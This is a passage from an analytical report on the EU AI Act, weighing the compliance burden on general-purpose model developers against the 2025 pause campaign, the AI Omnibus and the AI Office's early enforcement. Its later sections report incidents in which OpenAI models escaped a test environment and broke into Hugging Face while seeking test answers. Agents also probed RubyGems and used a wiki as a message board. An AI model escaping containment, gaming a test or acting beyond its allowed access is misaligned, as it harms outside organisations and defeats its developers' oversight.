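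Four meetings in under six months take some staff time, but far less than testing a model. They also show how much was still open to interpretation, which supports Kaplan's first objection. But signatories can raise unclear measures there and perhaps influence the answers. Meta does not take part, even though the meetings discuss the benchmark for its own compliance.

### Reading cost from a signature

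In 2025, a developer that wanted to sell in Europe had to comply with the Act whether or not it signed the Code. A signature therefore shows only that the developer preferred the Code to proving compliance another way. Companies would have signed even a very expensive Code if they had thought the alternative was worse.

The workload may have had little influence on Meta's decision, given the company's size. PPC Land reports that Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $225 billion and the maximum fine of 3% would be about $6.8 billion. If Meta's lawyers believe that signing changes the chance of such a fine by a tenth of a percentage point, that change is worth about $6.8 million, several times the EUR 1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for compliance with one very large model. Real fines may be far below the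 maximum, but even at a quarter of it, the change would be worth more than the estimated compliance cost. Two companies with the same workload could easily make opposite choices because their lawyers disagree about whether signing raises or lowers the risk of a fine.

In September 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all still signatories to the Code, and xAI was still signed up to one chapter. Any of them could have left. The Code was evidently bearable for them, at least in a year when the Commission could not yet fine anyone and had promised patience with signatories that were still catching up. Their staying is better evidence of this than their signing, because by then they had had a year to find out what the Code demanded.

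None of the signatories gave a figure for their compliance spending in the statements they made when they signed. The list of signatories also doesn't show which companies found the Code reasonable and which signed to avoid extra questions from regulators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements suggest they found it reasonable, and xAI's reluctant decision to sign only part of the Code perhaps suggests it feared the questions, but a company that signed out of fear would have little reason to say so.

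## The 2025 campaign to pause the Act and what it achieved

On 3 July 2025, the leaders of dozens of European companies published an open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, including the duties covered by the Code. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply a month later, and developers did not yet have to decide whether to sign the Code. Trade associations and several governments made similar requests at about that time. These appeals are useful as testimony about the burden, but those who made them had an interest in the outcome, and most did not develop general-purpose models.

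### Who signed the letter

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the campaign. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported 46 signatories on the day of publication, and the coalition's website later listed 58. They include executives from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Most of these companies use AI or build it into their products, so the high-risk rules concern them more directly than the duties for model providers.

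None of the large American developers signed. Ashcroft's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* names Meta and Google's owner Alphabet as signatories, but neither is on the list.

Two of the 58, Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, later signed the Code. Mistral committed to it by 11 July, at most eight days after asking for a two-year pause. The final Code came out in between, so Mistral's main worry may have been that it didn't know what the Code would require. Or it may still have wanted a pause but chosen the safer way to comply after the Commission refused one. Either way, Mistral evidently thought it could meet the Code's requirements.

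### What the signatories wanted

They asked for the pause to cover the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due in August 2025. A two-year pause would have delayed the rules for general-purpose models until August 2027.

Their reasons were mostly about EU regulation in general. They called the rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex", and noted that officials and standards bodies were still working on the guidelines and standards that companies needed. They also said the rules threatened Europe's ability to compete, citing Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report had urged the EU to regulate less. They wanted time to prepare, during which the EU would simplify the law.

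The only reason they gave specific to general-purpose models was that the Code had not yet come out. They did not object to the training summary, external testing or any other particular duty.

### Other appeals for a delay

Governments had raised the idea of a pause a month earlier. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland suggested one at a meeting of EU ministers in early June, and that the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. Ashcroft reports that Sweden's prime minister called the rules "confusing". BeBeez reports that start-ups including Synthesia, Lovable and Voi published their own letter a few days before the big companies did.

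American pressure was broader. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. In June, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish proposal, arguing that the Act's heaviest burdens fall on developers of general-purpose AI, most of them American, and that penalising those developers could cut European businesses off from tools they need.

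The campaign continued after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper from spring 2026 in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed pausing the whole Act, explicitly including the rules for these models, until at least August 2028. The pause would have suspended duties that companies had already been under for more than half a year.

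### The missing numbers

The July letter has no figures for staff time, compliance costs or delayed releases. Its signatories wrote that they employ hundreds of thousands of people, but did not say how many would work on complying with the Act.

Helzer and Torres put a small firm's initial costs at EUR 300,000 to 400,000, plus EUR 29,277 a year for each system. But these figures are for high-risk systems, and the first resembles the one from the 2021 dispute over quality management systems. They gave no figure for general-purpose models, where they said the burden was heaviest.

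The most detailed figures came in March 2026, in a statement from several industry groups. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs about EUR 500 billion a year across the EU, but that total covers regulation of every kind. A footnote in ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, the copy from a group of large European industrial companies, lists three costs that it says the 2021 estimates did not fully capture:

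- about EUR 100,000 a year for compliance staff
- more than EUR 200,000 for external certification
- 10% to 20% of management time, spent on implementing standards

In a company with ten managers, the last item would take 12 to 24 person-months a year. But certification and standards fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A general-purpose model doesn't need a certificate before release, and in 2025 its developer had no harmonised standard to implement.

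None of these figures measures what the duties cost a model developer. Developers may have had innocent reasons for not publishing such a figure. They may not have wanted competitors to know how many people work on safety, and in early July 2025 nobody outside the drafting process could confidently estimate the cost of complying with the final Code. But developers had had the third draft since the spring, and any of them could have published a rough range of person-months per model, which would have been more useful to the Commission than another statement about competitiveness.

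### Too much work, or unknown work

Most of the complaints were about uncertainty. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), said that the signatories did not question the need for regulation and that "their concern is legal certainty". Helzer and Torres wrote that the problem was "substance" as well as timing, but the substantive problem they described was vague language. Only their cost figures concern the amount of work compliance requires.

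The two problems have different remedies. If a duty takes ten person-months, postponing it for two years leaves a company with the same ten person-months of work. If nobody knows what the duty requires, a delay can save work, provided that someone uses the time to write guidance, because a company that starts without it may build the wrong thing. For example, a company that prepared from the third draft of the Code might have set up checks on whether its data suppliers had obeyed robots.txt, which the final text didn't require.

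The AI Office made this problem worse by delivering the Code late. It was due in early May 2025 and came out on 10 July, so companies had 23 days with the final text instead of about three months. If the initial work takes ten person-months, a company needs three or four people to finish it in three months but about 13 to finish it in 23 days, and few companies have that many suitable people free at short notice. The Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider came even later, on 18 July.

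The rush to comply affected fewer companies than it might seem, because models already on the market had two more years and fines would not start for another year. A developer that released a new flagship model in August or September 2025 had the best grounds for complaint.

Uncertainty about the Code explains only part of the opposition. Heise notes that more than 150 managers had urged the EU to reconsider its plans in 2023, before the Act was final and before any guidance on it was due. Some companies wanted less regulation, and the late guidance gave them a better argument for it.

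### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He explained that the deadlines were set in a law that Parliament and the member states had adopted, and that the Commission's job was to enforce it.

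Regnier was more flexible in the rest of the briefing. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he said that the date from which signatories would have to follow the Code was open to discussion. He also pointed to a help desk for companies and a package of simplifications due later in the year. Reporters asked about the standards for high-risk systems, and one said these would not be ready until summer 2026. Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready".

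That answer left a problem, because the Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if such tools were not ready in time, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported. By that test, the model rules no longer qualified for a pause once the Code came out on 10 July, but the high-risk rules probably would.

The Commission's later wording left room for a partial delay. In September, Commission official Yvo Volman told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

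### The case against a pause

Opponents of a delay replied on 9 July with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), signed by 43 organisations and nine individual experts, mostly academics. The organisations included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC, and The Future Society, which had called the cost of compliance negligible in a 2023 estimate.

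They argued that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and that the Commission should propose changes only after a full impact assessment and a public consultation. They also feared that a narrow amendment would grow. An earlier simplification package had started with sustainability reporting and, in their view, ended up gutting the EU's corporate responsibility rules. They added that reopening the AI Act would itself create uncertainty, since companies could no longer be sure which version to prepare for.

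The signatories' sharpest point was that industry should not benefit from the late standards, because it was mainly responsible for the delay: companies dominate the bodies that write them. If that is right, it is a good reason to distrust the request to delay the high-risk rules. It is less relevant to general-purpose models, since independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code. The signatories also said that industry had too much influence over the Code, but that is different from saying that industry delayed it.

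They were right about the lack of evidence, at least for model developers, since the companies' letter contained none. But they didn't estimate the burden either, so their letter doesn't show that the work is light.

When the Commission proposed its amendments anyway, many of the same groups used Amnesty International's *Open Letter* to ask lawmakers to reject them on procedural and substantive grounds. American groups also objected, arguing in EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026) that simplification had not appeased the Trump administration and had only given critics of EU law something new to use against it.

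### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its original plan tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and guidance, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure*. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, and reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

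The table compares the July 2025 request with the result.

| Rules | Original date | With a two-year pause | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2029 | August 2028 |

The campaign wanted a 24-month delay and got 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, 12 for those inside products, and none for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

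Industry was less successful on labelling. MLex's *Tech companies request more time to implement EU's AI rulebook* (2026) reported that in April 2026, 15 trade associations asked for a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, rather than the six months in the proposal. Lawmakers cut the six months to four, which gave systems already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December to comply.

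### What changed for model developers

Frontier developers got a few small concessions. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), developers may also use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in their models, but only when "strictly necessary", a condition lawmakers restored after the Commission tried to loosen it.

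They also got a new duty, because from 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban even to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A developer that sells such a generator may have to filter its training data, train the model to refuse, and correct the safeguards when users get around them.

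The larger change is to supervision. The Commission was already the only authority for general-purpose models, and its AI Office now also has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It supervises ChatGPT, for instance, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If an unrelated company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, national authorities supervise that tool. They also still supervise AI in some areas, such as policing, border management and finance.

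For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, enter a company's premises in the EU and examine its records. If it finds a violation, it can make the company pay for the investigation. The Commission's budget implies a cost of about EUR 109,000 a year per official, so a case that took three officials four months would cost the company about EUR 109,000. That is a small sum for a large developer, which would probably spend more on staff time answering the officials' questions.

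Dealing with one authority instead of 27 should still save work, especially for a developer that sells the same chatbot in every member state. The new powers could create more work than this saves, depending on how often the AI Office uses them.

### Why only the high-risk rules moved

The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that standards bodies had not finished the standards and member states had not set up the authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. Keeping the August 2026 date would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". Neither problem affected general-purpose models, because the Code and the guidelines existed and the AI Office was already in place. The Commission had said before the Code came out that any delay would depend on readiness, so this was not just an excuse invented afterwards. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) similarly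 describes the proposal as "calibration, not capitulation".

Timing also protected the model rules. When the letter came out, they were 30 days from taking effect, and only a new law could have stopped them. The AI Omnibus took more than eight months from proposal to entry into force. ERT points to a faster precedent, a delay to sustainability reporting that the Commission proposed in February 2025, but more than a month passed before Parliament even agreed to treat that proposal as urgent. By November, the model duties had applied for over three months and most of the large developers had signed the Code. Suspending the duties would have been awkward and penalised the companies that had prepared on time.

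Politics probably mattered too. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies, and governments lobbied on the companies' behalf. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz made an exemption for industrial machinery a priority, and he got it. The heaviest model duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. Mistral was the obvious European company to lobby against those duties, but it had signed the Code.

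Critics quoted in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) saw the agreement as Europe giving in to Big Tech. Large American companies that sell high-risk systems do benefit from the delay. But if lobbying by these companies or Washington had been decisive, it would likely have weakened the rules for the companies' own models first, and those rules kept their dates. Axel Voss, who negotiated the amendments for Parliament's largest group and wanted to go further, told Schaefer that the machinery exemption was the only substantial deregulation in the package.

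Lawmakers left the duties of model providers unchanged, but made no finding in the regulation on whether those duties were light or heavy. They wrote that compliance had become "heavier than expected", which they blamed on late standards and missing national authorities. They had no figures on the burden for model providers, since the Commission's savings estimates left those providers out and the companies asking for a pause had not supplied any.

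## What has been observed since the rules applied

Most contact between the AI Office and developers since August 2025 has been private. The public evidence comes mainly from the first formal requests for information and a series of security incidents that tested the reporting duty.

### A cooperative first year

Before the rules applied, the Commission promised that the AI Office would work closely with providers for the first year, especially those that followed the Code, as EUbusiness reported. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers sent the Office information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with it about how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". It planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where they weren't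 enough.

Mätzler, a lawyer who founded a firm that represents model providers in the EU, Prighter, describes the year in much the same way. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he calls the supervision of that period "very cooperative". He saw it first-hand, but he also sells help with compliance, so he has a commercial interest in contrasting a gentle first year with what came next.

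The dialogues took staff time, but the Commission's account doesn't give the number of meetings or attendees. For a company that was already talking to the Office every few weeks, the dialogues could be a larger burden than any single form.

Companies also left some required work undone. In September 2025, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* reported concerns about whether OpenAI's GPT-5 complied with the Act. Almost a year later, many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

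If a company hasn't written its training summary, its first-year spending would understate the cost of full compliance. The gap could be small if only the summary is missing, since it is a short document, but larger if the company also lacks the data records behind it.

### The powers of August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on schedule on 2 August (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) sorts these powers by article of the Act. The last column of the table adds the work each power is likely to cause.

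| Article | What the Commission can do | Likely work for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Finding records, writing answers and having lawyers check them |
| 92 | Test a model, or have someone else test it | Giving testers access and explaining how the model works |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Changing a product that customers may already use |
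| 101 | Impose fines | Legal defence |

The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules, so a careful company will have lawyers check every sentence it sends. But Cornelißen notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before an order under Article 93. During the dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding.

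Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. That conflicts with the Commission's own list of its powers, which includes restricting, withdrawing and recalling models. He makes a better practical point that such an order may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

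Whistleblowers and business customers can now also start an inquiry. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers and a channel for companies that build on a model and think its developer has broken the rules. A developer with hundreds of business customers could therefore face questions because one of them found its documentation inadequate. The Office is supported by a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing.

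### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed them in an interview with Euractiv on 26 August. Borak (2026) reported the same day, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. Boursorama reported the requests on 1 September, in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which may be why some summaries give a later date.

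Accounts differ on which companies received which requests. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. Borak reports that more than 30 companies received requests overall. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, and says separately that some developers of the most advanced models were asked about security. Euractiv's version fits Mätzler's, in which every recipient had to answer general questions and only providers of systemic-risk models received extra ones about Article 55. If that is right, most of the more than 30 companies probably received only the general questions.

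The Commission did not name the recipients. Officials confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic but not whether either had received a formal request, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a summary of a report by the Italian news agency ANSA. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

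In August, a company could apparently avoid a formal request by cooperating informally. It still had to spend time answering informal questions, but it ran less risk of a fine for a badly worded answer.

Most of the subjects Virkkunen listed correspond to something the Code already requires, so a signatory with a systemic-risk model should have much of the material on file.

| Subject of the questions | Where a signatory should already have an answer |
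|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft by people or by AI | Its Security Goal and the safeguards in its Model Report |
| Access for outside evaluators | The Model Report, which describes the testers' access and resources |
| Use of safety recommendations from outside | Partly in the Framework, which says how outsiders influence decisions |
| Monitoring models after release | Its records of monitoring and incidents |
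| Compliance with copyright law | Its copyright policy |
| Training data | The public summary |

The work needed to answer a request depends mostly on how complete the company's records are. Suppose two engineers and a lawyer need five working days to answer from complete records, which is 15 person-days, or three quarters of a person-month. If the same three people must first spend two months writing missing documents, the total is almost seven person-months, but six of those go to documents the Act already required. These durations are assumptions, and a short deadline would require more people at once.

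Mätzler's experience suggests that some companies were behind on compliance. He writes that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was "not as simple as the title may suggest". As he reads it, the AI Office assumed that providers had used the first year to check whether their models fell under the rules, draft the documentation and appoint a representative. It also assumed that they had either signed the Code or found another way to comply with each of its three chapters.

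A company that ignores such a request isn't fined immediately. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a penalty if it doesn't answer that one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October, despite the close dialogue, the EU was investigating the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

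As signatories, both companies could expect fewer formal questions than non-signatories, but that advantage evidently ends when something goes wrong. The Office had already seen documents from both and wanted more, so a frontier developer can't assume that one well-written set of documents will satisfy the Office on a subject.

Euronews reported requests but no finding that either company had broken the law. At the same time, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was also seeking information. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the FTC sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents. Their staff would have had to collect many of the same records for the FTC, so the European request added less work than it would have on its own, though each authority needs its own answers and legal review.

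### How often the AI Office can examine a provider

The number of officials limits how much work they can create for companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who gave a similar count of 38 people in the AI safety team, along with 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office.

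A unit of 36 could test about 12 models a year if its members spent a third of their time on testing and a full test took 12 person-months, as in the earlier example of the four compulsory risks. That would be enough to test one model from each of the 12 developers that Epoch AI found above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but fewer than two in five of the roughly 32 new models that the median forecast by Kumar and Manning implies for 2026.

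Reading takes far less time than testing. If an official needs two weeks to study a Model Report and write questions about it, 32 reports take only 16 person-months. Frontier developers can therefore expect officials to read everything they submit and ask about much of it, but to test only some of their models. The Commission can also hire outsiders to run tests, so its staff numbers don't strictly limit how much testing gets done. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

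Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office has only about 35 people on enforcement, so it should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. If the Office takes this advice, OpenAI and Anthropic will get more attention than the averages above suggest, and a smaller company that has just crossed the threshold may get little.

The Commission has requested 38 extra posts, but these still depend on the EU's 2027 budget and are mainly for supervising AI systems, so they may not add many people to examine models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is a little more than twice the size of the current safety and compliance teams combined.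 An increase to that level would probably mean more questions for every provider, though better-staffed regulators might also answer companies' questions faster.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

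Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code sets this limit at five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. But Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv's account and Benifei's complaint can both be true if OpenAI notified the Office at about the time it published the post, or if the Office did not share the notification.

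The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. A report to the AI Office has the same weakness, since the provider writes it. To check the account, officials would need access to the logs, and their examination would take more of OpenAI's staff time than the report did.

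Most of the work on this incident would probably have been necessary without the Act. Another company had been hacked and had gone to the police, so OpenAI had to find out what had happened. The Act added the work of putting the findings into the required form and keeping the Office informed.

### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

Two other cases raised the question of what counts as "serious".

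| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 | Independent researchers published an account on 11 September | No |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Yes |
| OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |

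Cornelißen writes on the wiki that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that there had been an incident report. Euractiv reported eleven days later that OpenAI had filed none. Euractiv had been questioning the Commission directly about OpenAI's reports, so its version seems somewhat more reliable, but the two accounts may differ over what counts as a formal report.

The researchers say the agents at RubyGems tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says it could not confirm this, and that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the reporting duty fairly narrowly, and notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

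Reading the incident-reporting rules narrowly saves a company paperwork now but increases its legal risk later. Reporting everything would reduce its risk of fines but could bring more questions from officials. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regnier, speaking for the Commission, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take.

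In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. This is new work of the kind the Code requires, but OpenAI had several reasons to do it. The press and current and former employees of AI companies were putting pressure on it, and the heads of the leading laboratories had just agreed to do more on safety. It would therefore be a mistake to count the whole framework as part of the AI Act's compliance burden.

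### Whether the duties cover models in testing

A larger dispute, over whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing, could change how much developers have to monitor. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The incidents at Hugging Face and at the organisations whose systems an Anthropic model entered happened during tests.

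Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Office would not enforce the rules during testing but could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute agreed with the Commission, telling MLex that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for a model that leaves a controlled environment.

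The Commission's reading seems more natural in the Hugging Face case. An attack on a live company is hard to describe as contained testing, and the Digital SME Alliance notes that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product available in Europe. The answer is less clear for a model that has never been sold anywhere. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable, even though this one was.

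The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, answered that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Companies made a similar complaint in 2025, but most of them wanted less regulation, while Lagodinsky wants the rules to reach further.

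Escapes may be rare, so reporting them would take developers little time. But a company can only report an escape it notices, and noticing escapes reliably means monitoring a very large number of internal test runs. If the duty clearly covers testing, developers that don't monitor those runs will have to start, while those that already do, for their own protection, will mostly have to add a procedure for telling the AI Office.

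### Release dates and American delays

If the duties were slowing releases in Europe, models should appear there later than in the United States, but the release dates are hard to establish. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the models involved in the incidents were available in the EU.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the Digital SME Alliance described it as available in Europe before enforcement began on 2 August. Any delay in launching it in Europe was therefore shorter than a month, and there may have been none. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. A developer that left all its compliance work until a model was finished, as in the slow version of the earlier calendar, would struggle to keep up that pace unless it worked on several models at once.

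OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6, but DW reports that it did so at the request of the US government, and that President Donald Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. The government also temporarily restricted OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology to keep it from American adversaries. Cornelißen cites blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as an example of how quickly Europeans can lose access to a model.

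A European launch date alone is weak evidence of the AI Act's effect. A product may arrive late because of American security policy or European data-protection or competition law. Comparing European and American launch dates can also miss a real delay, because a company that holds back a model everywhere until it finishes its European risk assessment will launch on the same day in both places. Attributing a delay to the Act requires the company's stated reason as well as the dates, and preferably a record of when the model was ready.
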